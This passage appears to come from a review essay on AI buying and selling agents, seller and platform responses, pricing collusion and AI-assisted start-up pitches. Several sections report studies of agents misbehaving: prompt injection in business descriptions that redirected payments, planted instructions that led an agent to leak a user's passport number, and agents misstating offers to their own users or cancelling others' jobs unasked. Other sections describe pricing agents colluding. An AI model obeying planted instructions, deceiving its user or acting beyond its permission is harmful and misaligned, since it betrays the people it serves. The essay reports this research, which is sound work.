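This habit should be easy to correct once someone knows about it, because a developer could have the agent wait for three proposals before reading any. But the customer sees only a meal that roughly fits her request, so she may not notice the habit.

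### Instructions planted in a sales pitch

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it used tactics that shops use on people, such as invented awards, invented satisfied customers or alarming claims about rivals. The rest was prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although the stronger prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

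A seller can therefore use prompt injection as a form of advertising. The attacker gets an ordinary sale that should have gone to someone else, without needing to steal a password or card number. The customer may never find out, because she receives the meal she ordered. Honest restaurants lose business and have no way of seeing why.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the invented awards and the planted instructions but missed the price change in 90% of the checkout tests. Resisting a sales pitch and noticing an unannounced change on a page seem to be quite different abilities, and we learn little about one by testing the other.

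Liu compared several kinds of pressure in negotiations over things such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. His test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 situations. An agent faces each one seven times, and the counterparty uses a different tactic each time. Four of the tactics change only what the counterparty says, so any difference in the results comes from the wording. The main score, faithful success, requires the agent to reach the right outcome (a deal within the mandate, or no deal if none is possible) without breaking the user's limit, acting without her permission or giving away her secrets.

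Across 17 open-weight models, false urgency and invented rules had no significant effect. An instruction planted by the counterparty lowered faithful success by 12 points, and did so in all 17 models. Individual models followed the planted instruction in 5% to 57% of cases. One agent gave out its user's home address and passport number in response to a fake compliance check.

False urgency worked very well on the agents in DECEPTICON, so Liu's results don't show that agents are immune to the pressure that works on people. Liu's agents had explicit limits, so they could check an expiring offer against a number. His main score also doesn't depend on the price within those limits, so an agent that hurried into a slightly worse deal would still pass. The planted instruction targets the agent's understanding of who is entitled to give it orders, and a clear price limit doesn't help with that.

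### What the agent gives away

The models' rates of faithful success in Liu's test ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-following program reached 92%, although Liu wrote it knowing how he had built the scenarios. Reaching a deal often didn't mean that a model had served its user, since 48% of the models' 13,755 agreements broke at least one of the duties that Liu scored.

The agents were much better at respecting their users' limits than at keeping those limits secret. They agreed to something worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but told the counterparty what the limit was in 2% to 80%. Even the best model, Gemma-4-26B, sometimes revealed the limit. In one dispute over an internet bill, the company had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the state unless she got at least $145, and she ended up with $145.

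In a further test on two models, disclosing the limit in the opening message lowered the user's score by about 0.3 on Liu's surplus scale, though his scripted counterparty is harsher than most.

Fixes were tested on only one model, with mixed results. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A program designed to block unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't read the messages, so it couldn't prevent disclosures. Stricter instructions reduced the breaches but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

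Keeping a buyer's maximum price secret may not be enough. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer's agent shopped for headphones for people who would pay at most $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. In one version, the agent knew the maximum and was told to keep it confidential. In the other, it had only a description of the person, such as a consultant who flies a lot and wants reliable noise cancellation. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and guessed the buyer's maximum.

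The guesses were more accurate when the agent had a description of the person than when it had a secret budget. For each extra dollar the person would pay, the guess rose by $1.00 with the description and $0.21 with the budget, and the average errors were $48 and $92. Removing every mention of the person's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation barely changed the result. An agent shopping for the consultant asks about comfort on long flights, and one shopping for a student asks about a $40 difference in price, so the questions reveal how much the person would pay.

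Alavi and Nozari point out that no instruction can fix this, because the agent is doing what its user wants. But they wrote the descriptions to suggest particular budgets. Some real consultants are very stingy, so a seller would guess an actual buyer's budget less accurately. A person who shops for herself gives away similar clues, and the experiment doesn't show whether her agent gives away more. Still, a longer interview gets the user a better-matched product and probably gives the seller a better idea of what she will pay.

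### Changing sides, and behaving differently in company

Agents can also lose track of whom they represent. *Echoing* (2025) reports that when a customer's agent talks to a company's agent, either may drift into the other's role, and that the customer's agent does so more often. The proposed explanation is that developers train models mostly to serve customers on a company's behalf, so acting as the customer reverses the role they learned. That is plausible, but part of the difference comes from the experiment's design. It compared 20 models as customers with only three as sellers, which the researchers had chosen partly because they rarely drifted.

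A user who stays involved can keep the agent working in her interest, though with some odd side effects. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran seven bargaining games with eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In half of the 11,200 runs compared, neither agent had a user to talk to. In the rest, one agent could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

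When one side had a user, its payout rose by an average of 13.7%, though the increase for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 1.7%. Much of the average gain came from what the user said at the start, since an opening conversation alone raised the payout by 7.0%, while a user who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" didn't raise it at all. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and 12% in the sale of a bicycle. Having a user made no significant difference in two games where both players could gain by trading items they valued differently. A user therefore seems mostly to help their side win a larger share of a fixed surplus, in which case much of the benefit might disappear if the other side had a user too.

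The agents also behaved worse when others were present. Misconduct towards the counterparty, such as misstating earlier offers or threatening to go to nonexistent buyers, roughly doubled. In 14.3% of games the agent mistreated its own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

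None of this misconduct was associated with higher payouts, so it doesn't look like hard bargaining that went too far. It also persisted with a user who contributed nothing. Pan and colleagues used one model to play the user and another to judge misconduct. A real person might catch a false report or push back. But people who use an agent to avoid a salesman's false deadlines may be annoyed if the agent also gives them false deadlines.

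### When everyone has an agent

Even honest agents can serve their users badly if each one works for only one person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The users in each group had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. The models were all from 2026 and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

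The coordinator did better in all four settings. In the setting with a shared computing budget, Opus 5 reached 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose members could message one another, and 7% as a team whose members couldn't. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often.

Nobody was trying to cheat anyone in these tests. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. At the clinic, an urgent patient could get a slot before the deadline only if someone with a routine appointment was moved. Opus 5's agents often booked their patient on a later day, after the deadline.

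GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault. They cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall. All the agents in a run used the same model, but if models had been mixed, a user whose agent didn't interfere with others' jobs would probably have lost out.

Fairly simple instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, above the 84% that a coordinator achieved without those instructions. The agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on relevant information from other callers and book before ending the call. The improvement suggests that they were capable enough but lacked a clear idea of how hard to push. However, the researchers who wrote the instructions could see what had gone wrong across the whole clinic, which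 a single patient can't.

The coordinator's advantage isn't a reason to give up personal agents either. Paliskara and colleagues mostly scored the result for the group, so a coordinator that sacrificed one user's job for a more valuable one would count as doing the right thing, though the user who lost the job might disagree. A coordinator also has to know everyone's wishes and decide whose matter most, and Kapoor and colleagues don't want platforms to have that kind of power.

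### From simulations to real markets

Simulations are good at isolating causes but much worse at predicting how often things will go wrong. Liu could measure the cost of a single sentence, which nobody can do with a real house sale. But every DECEPTICON task contained a trick, so its 70% failure rate doesn't mean that an agent would fail in 70% of ordinary purchases. Similarly, Liu's figure for agreements that broke a duty depends on how often his counterparties applied pressure and how tempting he made the secrets.

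The choice of models is also a problem. The only tests here that exposed both people and agents to the same tricks used models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Pan et al. and Paliskara et al. tested much newer models and still found serious faults, but these were of a different kind, and neither study included people for comparison. Liu left out the leading commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where he could. A current model might avoid most dark patterns, but the evidence on model size and reasoning is a reason not to assume so.

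Direct comparisons so far give little support to the idea that an agent is harder to exploit than its user. On deceptive pages, agents from 2025 did about as badly as people or much worse. None of these tests put people and agents through the same long, skilful sales conversation, where an agent's lack of fear or embarrassment should help most.

Bansal and colleagues also note that neither side of their simulated market could adapt to what had happened before. A real restaurant that noticed agents accepting the first proposal they received would start answering within a second, and a seller who found that false deadlines no longer worked would try another tactic.

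## Models and simulations of how sellers respond to buyers' agents

A hotel has no reason to change its prices when one guest's agent saves her $10. But if half its guests have such agents, it has to replace the lost revenue and may change its prices for everyone, including people without agents. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a field experiment in which a shopping tool that displayed prices with all fees included removed most of the overcharge for its users. The experiment doesn't show what sellers would charge if most shoppers had the tool. The evidence on that question comes mainly from economic models and simulations.

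### Cheap search and crowded markets

Shahidi and colleagues base their economic case for agents on the time that agents save people. Someone looking for a holiday rental might write to five owners and give up haggling after two evenings. Her agent could negotiate with dozens of owners at once and start a year and a half before the holiday. Agents should also reduce the profits that firms make from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone plan that doesn't suit their usage. If agents reliably send buyers to the better product, firms have more reason to improve their products and less reason to advertise them.

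Saving people effort also causes congestion. When a tailored cover letter takes no effort to write, each jobseeker may sensibly send hundreds, and employers then have more trouble finding the right candidate. Employers also can no longer tell from a letter whether the applicant cares about this particular job. Investors reading founders' pitches may have the same problem.

Prices may not fall much either. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Firms can make their prices harder to compare, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to do this more as agents get better at comparing. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because a buyer who has found exactly the bicycle she wanted is less willing to settle for a cheaper one.

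Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect markets to change their rules. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets sites charge agents for reading their pages, and platforms could similarly charge for posts. A $1 charge per job application would hardly bother someone applying for five jobs, but it would make sending 5,000 applications expensive.

Agents could also make better matching systems practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for matching two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. It requires everyone to rank their options, and few people would want to rank a thousand flats or jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about its user's tastes. The match would be only as good as the agent's knowledge of its user, which was the weak point in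 Anthropic's book market.

### Who pays when agents avoid a fee

Suppose renting out a car for a day costs a company $80. It advertises the car at $70 and adds a $10 extra that customers could cancel online but never do. Everyone pays $80, and the company breaks even. Then half the customers get agents that cancel the extra. The company takes in an average of $75 per customer, so to break even it has to raise the advertised price by $10 × 0.5 = $5.

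| | Customers with agents pay | Customers without agents pay | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| With agents, old price | $70 | $80 | $75 |
| With agents, new price | $75 | $85 | $80 |

Customers without agents (bystanders) pay the $5 increase on top of the fee. In general, if the fee is f and a share a of customers avoid it, the advertised price rises by a × f, so each customer with an agent saves only (1 − a) × f. When 90% of customers have agents, each of them saves $1 and each bystander pays $9 more than before. Each bystander therefore pays the most when few are left, and those few may well be the people who found it hardest to get an agent.

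Huang and Xiao take this reasoning from older models of hidden fees by Gabaix and Laibson and by Armstrong and Vickers. It also applies without AI, because customers who pay a hidden fee already subsidise careful customers who avoid it.

The calculation assumes that the company keeps its fee and the bystanders stay. A rival that charged $80 with no fee would be $5 cheaper for bystanders. If they noticed and switched, the first company would be left renting $80 cars to agents' users for $75. So the burden can last only while bystanders overlook the fee or no rival offers a price without one.

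### Thirty simulated car-rental markets

Huang and Xiao simulated a market much like this one. One language model played 200 renters, each with a day of errands to run, and another played six rental companies. Renting out a car cost the companies $80 a day, but they advertised it at about $70. They made up the difference with two charges hidden in a twenty-clause agreement. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid, by driving to a pump. The other was a preselected add-on of up to $12, which an agent could cancel online if the renter approved the agent's plan.

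Half the renters got agents, and a tenth of all renters were permanent bystanders. The companies could change their rates and fees, move the fees to an appendix, or make cancelling harder, for example by accepting cancellations only by phone. Huang and Xiao also ran each market with the companies' choices fixed, to separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the companies' response.

People with agents saved $13.70 per day when the companies did not adapt, but only $8.70 once the companies did. The companies raised the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered a little over half the fee revenue they had lost.

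Lower bills account for $5.00 of the $8.70, and the other $3.70 came from getting a car more often. Renters without agents ended about 15% of their days with no car, because they used up their free hours without finishing a booking, and had to take taxis for $120. People sometimes put off booking until it is too late, but probably not as often as one day in seven, so $5.00 is the better guide to what a person might save.

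The agents helped mostly by getting the add-on cancelled in time. Unaided renters opened the small print on 82.5% of days, yet they cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. With an agent that could cancel for them, 97% of cancellations were on time, compared with 93% with an agent that could only advise and remind. This favours advisers, at least for users who follow advice as faithfully as these simulated ones did. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, the success rate with an agent fell to 13%. Few companies in the main simulation obstructed cancellation, but a real company could do so cheaply.

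### Why the bystanders hardly paid more

Before running these markets, Huang and Xiao forecast the results with a simpler simulation that had no language models, in which renters behaved at fixed rates and companies followed a pricing formula. In the forecast, bystanders paid $3.60 more per day after other people got agents. In the thirty markets, they paid $0.40 more, with a 95% interval from −$0.60 to $1.30.

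The companies in the thirty markets raised their daily rate, but they also cut both fees, and about a fifth of the time they charged no fees. When a company drops a fee, bystanders stop paying it too. The share of rentals on which bystanders paid for the add-on was 30 percentage points lower, which offset most of the higher rate. The forecast increase in the daily rate was $9.60, more than twice the actual increase.

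The result depended heavily on which model played the companies. When Huang and Xiao replaced only that model, 87% of the companies' offers had no fees. When a second family of models played every role, bystanders saved $4.70 a day. But when the original companies faced simple programmed renters who didn't read the terms, half of the companies obstructed cancellation and bystanders paid $5.60 more, although the $5.60 estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

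The version with renters who don't read may be the most relevant to people. A study that tracked real shoppers found that between 0.1% and 1% opened the small print, while the simulated renters opened it on 82.5% of days. Huang and Xiao had set a limit on this beforehand, and their model exceeded it. They went ahead under a fallback plan and describe the market as one of "tireless readers who under-execute". Renters who read the terms can choose a company without fees, which gives companies a reason to drop their fees. Most real bystanders won't read the terms, so the burden could still appear in a real market.

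The average over thirty markets also combines conflicting results. The first ten markets, the only ones in the original plan, showed a burden of $1.70, with an interval just above zero. The next twenty, which Huang and Xiao announced before running them, showed a small saving. Prices were still changing when the simulation ended. The unassisted players in the chip-trading game also seemed to gain from other people's agents, but nobody in that game could charge a hidden fee.

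### What buyers learn from earlier buyers

Agents could also affect bystanders through the information their searches produce. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a series of people hiring caterers. Before booking, each person can check whether a caterer is free on the day or can cook without nuts, and the platform passes the results on to later customers.

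Checking a caterer is worthwhile when the chance that the caterer passes, times the gain from one who passes, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose the gain is $100, customers estimate the chance at 50%, and a check costs $20 of someone's time. The expected gain is $50, so customers check. Then the caterer fails a few checks through bad luck, and the estimate drops to 15%. The expected gain is now $15, so customers stop checking and never learn that their estimate is too low. If an agent can check for $2, customers keep checking and the estimate recovers. Lucier and colleagues prove that, when prices are fixed, cheaper checks never make customers worse off in the long run.

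More thorough checks can do harm if the platform records only whether a caterer passed. A caterer who is busy that Saturday then looks the same as one who can't cook without nuts, and a thorough check gives good caterers more ways to fail. Lucier and colleagues simulated 15 firms and 5,000 customers. With the most thorough checks, an average of 13.3 firms remained in use if the platform recorded which check each firm had failed, but only 6.7 if it didn't. Even without those records, customers still did better with thorough checks than with crude ones.

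Platforms can record the details without publishing people's conversations. In this model, counts of how often each firm passed each check are enough, though Lucier and colleagues warn that even counts can reveal something sensitive.

Thorough checks can also reduce competition when firms set their own prices. If a crude check passes three caterers, they have to compete for the customer, but if a thorough check passes only one, that caterer can charge close to the most the customer would pay. The customer is more likely to get a suitable caterer but may keep less of the gain. Lucier and colleagues show that this can leave customers worse off overall, even when the market has learned about every firm correctly.

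The model assumes loyal agents, truthful feedback and customers who search as well as possible. Agents that search as little as those in Magentic Marketplace would gain less from easier search than the model predicts.

### Platforms and sellers that learn an agent's habits

Sellers can also adapt to the way agents choose. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. The paper simulates a platform, six sellers and a shopping agent with biases of this kind. By trial and error, the platform learned how much weight to give sellers' payments in its rankings, and the sellers learned how much to manipulate their product descriptions.

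Buyers' surplus, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37% when both the platform and the sellers learned, and by 27% when only the platform did. When only the sellers learned, it rose by almost 10%, because the platform still ranked products by quality and the better sellers could afford to promote theirs more. Affonso calls the result when both learned collusion, although the platform and sellers never communicated. Competition law usually requires some kind of coordination, so it would be hard to apply to a case like this.

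In a further test, the sellers' tactics did harm only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment. This suggests that platforms could easily prevent the harm by including other factors in the ranking, if they have a reason to do so. The shopping agent was also a fixed formula, not a language model, and its preference for certain page positions alone was enough to cause a 29% loss. A real developer who learned of such a bias could have the agent read the listings in random order.

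### Selling agents that keep prices high

A buyer's agent gains little from comparing every seller if they all charge too much. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet the prices settled well above the competitive level. The result also held with GPT-5.2.

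Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Agents whose instructions repeated the goal of profit earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then set substantially higher prices. A shop could therefore overcharge because of a phrase its owner thought harmless.

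It is less clear whether these high prices would last if sellers were more varied. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested different combinations of agents, most of them running on DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent here is one instructed to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
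| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers often helped buyers, but a difference in model size didn't, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Adding sellers helped buyers only from the fourth seller onwards. If real markets behave like this, finding a fifth seller helps an agent's user more than finding a third.

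How a firm runs its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers and ordinary pricing software usually ends up charging little more than cost. Language-model agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing plans only every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone.

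In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents selling goods colluded more openly when they could talk privately. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's public prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence because competition can also bring sellers of identical goods to the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were.

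California's law on algorithmic pricing, AB 325, took effect in January 2026. According to SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, it targets only explicit collusion through shared pricing tools. It would seem not to cover two shops whose separate agents raise prices without communicating.

### A mediator for bargaining agents

Even if nobody colludes, people can choose agents that leave both sides worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a mediator, such as the platform hosting the negotiation, should influence which agents people use. The mediator could ban some agents or tools, subsidise others, or recommend a pair of agents to the two sides.

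In one example, two parties negotiate a contract. Each chooses between an expensive, capable model and a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Whatever the other does, the first party is better off with the cheap model, and the second is better off with the cheap model and the tool. They each end up with a payoff of 3.90. If both had used the expensive model without the tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

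If the mediator bans the tool, both parties still choose the cheap model, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. Their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party's payoff falls slightly. If the second party is a buyer, the mediator has raised the total by keeping her from looking up the market price.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on bargaining between 13 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well out of date. Allowing only Gemini models, and excluding one older version of Gemini, raised the two sides' combined payoff by 11%. With the older version included, the parties could have ended up worse off than with no restriction. Recommending a pair of models, and giving users vouchers when both sides followed the recommendation, raised the combined payoff by 30%, though the vouchers cost about a third of the gain. A mediator would therefore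 need to measure how well every pair of models bargains, and do so again whenever a company releases a new model.

It would also need to be neutral. A platform that sells its own models would profit from a rule that allowed no others, whether or not the rule helped its users. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can hurt some of the people involved, and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off. That requirement would rule out the ban on the price tool in their example.

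## Venture pitching when founders and investors both use optimised agents

Start-up investors have to judge whether a company that may consist of two people and an idea will one day be worth a great deal. The founders know more about the company than investors do, and all founders have a reason to sound confident. Investors therefore treat the pitch as a signal from which to infer the company's quality. This works only if founders of good companies tend to pitch better than founders of weak ones.

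Accelerators give young companies a small investment and a period of support, and many ask applicants for a pitch video. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) collected 1,139 of these videos from applicants to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. The median video lasted 68 seconds, and the accelerators funded 8.5% of the companies.

### What sways investors besides the company

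Hu and Ma used software to measure the founders' facial expressions ten times a second, along with their tone of voice and choice of words. They combined these measurements into one score for how positive the delivery was. When people compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the software about which was more positive nearly 90% of the time.

Accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Warm, friendly language helped, while founders who talked more about their ability did worse.

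The effect hardly changed when Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education and work experience, which is evidence against the explanation that better founders are simply more cheerful. Among start-ups that had received early funding, those whose pitches were one standard deviation more positive were 8.9 percentage points less likely to raise more venture capital and 4.3 points less likely to still be operating. This suggests that a cheerful pitch is not a reliable sign of a good company.

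Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for cheerful founders, so a less cheerful founder gets money only if the company looks unusually promising. This is plausible, but they compared averages, and a lower bar affects only borderline companies. An investor with the same bar for everyone could produce the same result if more of the cheerful founders' companies were just above it. The samples were also small (132 to 174 companies), and few of the companies had existed long enough to be sold or listed on a stock exchange, which is how venture funds make most of their money.

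In an experiment, 102 business students each watched ten pitches and earned course credit for choosing companies that did well. They thought companies with more positive pitches were more likely to survive, but these companies were actually less likely to. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the resulting bias to mistaken beliefs and the rest to taste. However, their calculation counts the whole difference between belief and outcome as the students' error, and their other results suggest a smaller role for beliefs. Students were 12.5 percentage points more likely to invest when a pitch was one standard deviation more positive, and still 6.7 points more likely after accounting for their beliefs about the company's survival. An agent with good survival statistics could correct an investor's mistaken beliefs, but it couldn't remove their taste for positive pitches.

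Investors also respond to who is pitching. *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (Brooks, Huang and colleagues, 2014) kept the content of pitches the same and varied the presenter. People chose the version presented by a man 68% of the time, according to MIT News' *Study says attractive men fare best in gaining venture capital*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that good looks made men 36% more persuasive. In Hu and Ma's videos, delivery mattered about nine times as much for all-female teams as for all-male ones.

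The bias doesn't always favour men. *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (2020) reports that investors receiving randomised pitch emails favoured female and Asian founders. That result mainly reflects which emails investors opened, since only about 1% replied. Investors who favour women when opening emails may still prefer presentations by men.

Founders can use research like this to improve their pitches. Hu advises founders to smile more and sound more passionate, and investors to concentrate on hard data, according to the UBC Sauder business school. If all founders follow the advice, investors will learn even less from a smile than they do now. Enthusiasm may also help only up to a point. Georgia Tech's *Entrepreneurs Excitement and Enthusiasm* describes an analysis of 1,460 Kickstarter videos in which founders who stayed at peak excitement for too long did worse. An AI coach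 could help a founder find the right level of enthusiasm.

### When almost everyone pitches well

Suppose 100 of 1,000 start-ups are good. Without AI, 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones pitch well. With AI agents to write and rehearse their pitches, the rates rise to 95% and 90%. The investor can also check a company's records, and 90% of good companies and 10% of weak ones pass.

| What the investor knows | Good companies | Weak companies | Chance that the company is good |
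|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It pitched well, without agents | 80 | 180 | 80/260 = 31% |
| It pitched well, with agents | 95 | 810 | 95/905 = 10.5% |
| It passed the check | 90 | 90 | 90/180 = 50% |

The agents improve almost everyone's pitch, so an investor can now learn almost nothing from a good one, even if no founder lies. This is because good companies pitch well only about 1.06 times as often as weak ones when both use agents, down from 4 times as often without them.

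The investor also has more work to do. She used to check 260 companies to find 72 good ones, and now she has to check 905 to find about 86, assuming that she checks only companies that pitch well and that the check and the pitch err independently. Checks per good company rise from 3.6 to 10.6, and only half the companies that pass both the pitch and the check are good, down from 80%.

Agents could also make pitches more informative. If they raised the share of good companies that pitch well to 95% and left the share of weak ones at 20%, a good pitch would mean a 35% chance that the company is good, compared with 31% before. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models this possibility by treating the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. An evaluator's best estimate of expertise has an average squared error of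 (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between pitch quality and expertise, and σ² is the variance of expertise. If ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the error rises 12%, from 0.75σ² to 0.84σ². AI lowers ρ if the boost is unrelated to expertise, because the boost then adds noise, but raises ρ if experts gain much more than everyone else.

Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 people online in 2023 to write start-up pitches or job applications. Each person wrote for a field they had worked in and for one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people, who had experience of investing or hiring, estimated whether each writer had worked in the field.

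ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. It also made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as a background check or market research. But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate. In that group, experts gained more than non-experts, possibly because they knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct the chatbot.

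These effects are much smaller than the fall from 31% to 10.5% in the example. Newer models might have a larger effect. Evaluators in the experiment also knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, but investors usually don't. And experience in retail or education is only one part of what makes a good company.

Investors can't infer much from how compelling an AI-written pitch is, because GPT-4 may be able to write a compelling one for any company. In a survey by Clarify Capital, a finance company, 80% of 500 investors and business owners found GPT-4's pitch decks compelling, against 39% for decks made by people (Fortune, 2023). The survey didn't measure whether the more compelling decks belonged to better companies.

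### Why founders pay for an advantage that disappears

Founders may keep paying to improve their pitches even when they would all be better off if nobody did. Suppose two founders with equally good companies have an even chance of winning an investment worth 100 to either of them. Spending 10 on optimisation raises a founder's chance to 70% if the other spends nothing. If both spend, each founder's chance returns to 50%. The table shows the first founder's expected gain after costs.

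| | Rival spends nothing | Rival spends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder spends nothing | 50 | 30 |
| Founder spends 10 | 60 | 40 |

Spending leaves her 10 better off whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore spend, and each ends up with 40 instead of 50. Together they pay 20 to whoever sells the optimisation, and the investor still chooses between the same two companies. Both founders would gain by agreeing not to spend, but neither can easily check whether the other used an agent.

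Cheap AI makes this contest less wasteful. If optimisation costs 1 instead of 10, both founders still buy it, but each ends up with 49. They would stop buying it only if the price rose above 20. But a low price also lets weak companies afford it, so the investor learns less. If someone sells a better agent for 10, the contest could start again with that agent.

A founder who refuses to use an agent, or can't get one, has only a 30% chance of being picked over a rival who uses one. If hers is the better company, the investor loses too, because he will probably pick the rival. A charge for each pitch, like the one suggested for job applications, wouldn't stop founders from polishing the pitches they send.

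### What happened to cover letters

Employers had this problem before investors did. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score proposals for coding jobs, giving most weight to signs that the freelancer had read the job post. Before chatbots, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances as much as lowering the price by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. This preference made sense because freelancers who put more effort into a proposal were also more likely to complete the job.

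For jobs posted after March 2024, the same increase in score was worth only about $15. Scores no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, higher scores were associated with less effort.

The proposals' average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and the scores became more spread out. Employers could still see large differences between proposals, but they could learn less from those differences about the people who sent them.

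Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and employers were slightly better off because lower prices more than made up for weaker work. The real market hasn't reached that point, since employers still give some weight to proposals.

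Investors probably couldn't make up for choosing the wrong companies by paying less for their stakes. A fund may earn most of its profit from one or two companies, and paying less for the others won't help much if it misses those.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site when it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the writer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters had taken work, so freelancers who wrote their own got less credit for it.

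Employers relied more on reputation instead. The correlation between a freelancer's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the launch, although effects could take longer to appear.

In venture capital, the nearest equivalents to a reputation score are a previous successful company, a famous employer and an introduction from someone the investor trusts. First-time founders often have none of these. AI could make it easier for founders without them to write a good pitch, while also giving investors a reason to put less weight on the pitch.

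### AI-written pitches and AI screeners

Evidence about AI-written pitches in real venture funding is still mostly anecdotal. In Thomvest's *AI on Both Sides of the Table*, Charles Hudson of Precursor Ventures says AI has brought him more unsolicited pitches but not better ones. He describes ten teams working on the same problem with the same models and the same AI-written pitch. He can judge only the AI-written pitches he recognises as such, so he may be overlooking good ones that he assumes a person wrote.

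More is known about the investors' side. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, interviewed 30 people at funds that use AI heavily. One fund's system screens about 1,000 start-ups a week and forwards a few dozen. Another fund estimates that its partners look directly at only the top 5% to 7% of teams. At such funds, software often reads a pitch before any person does. It may also find a company before the founders write a pitch, by monitoring company registers, job advertisements and web traffic.

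People still make the final decision at almost all of these funds. The funds' backers expect a person to be accountable for it, and some funds that considered letting a model cast an advisory vote found the models too agreeable.

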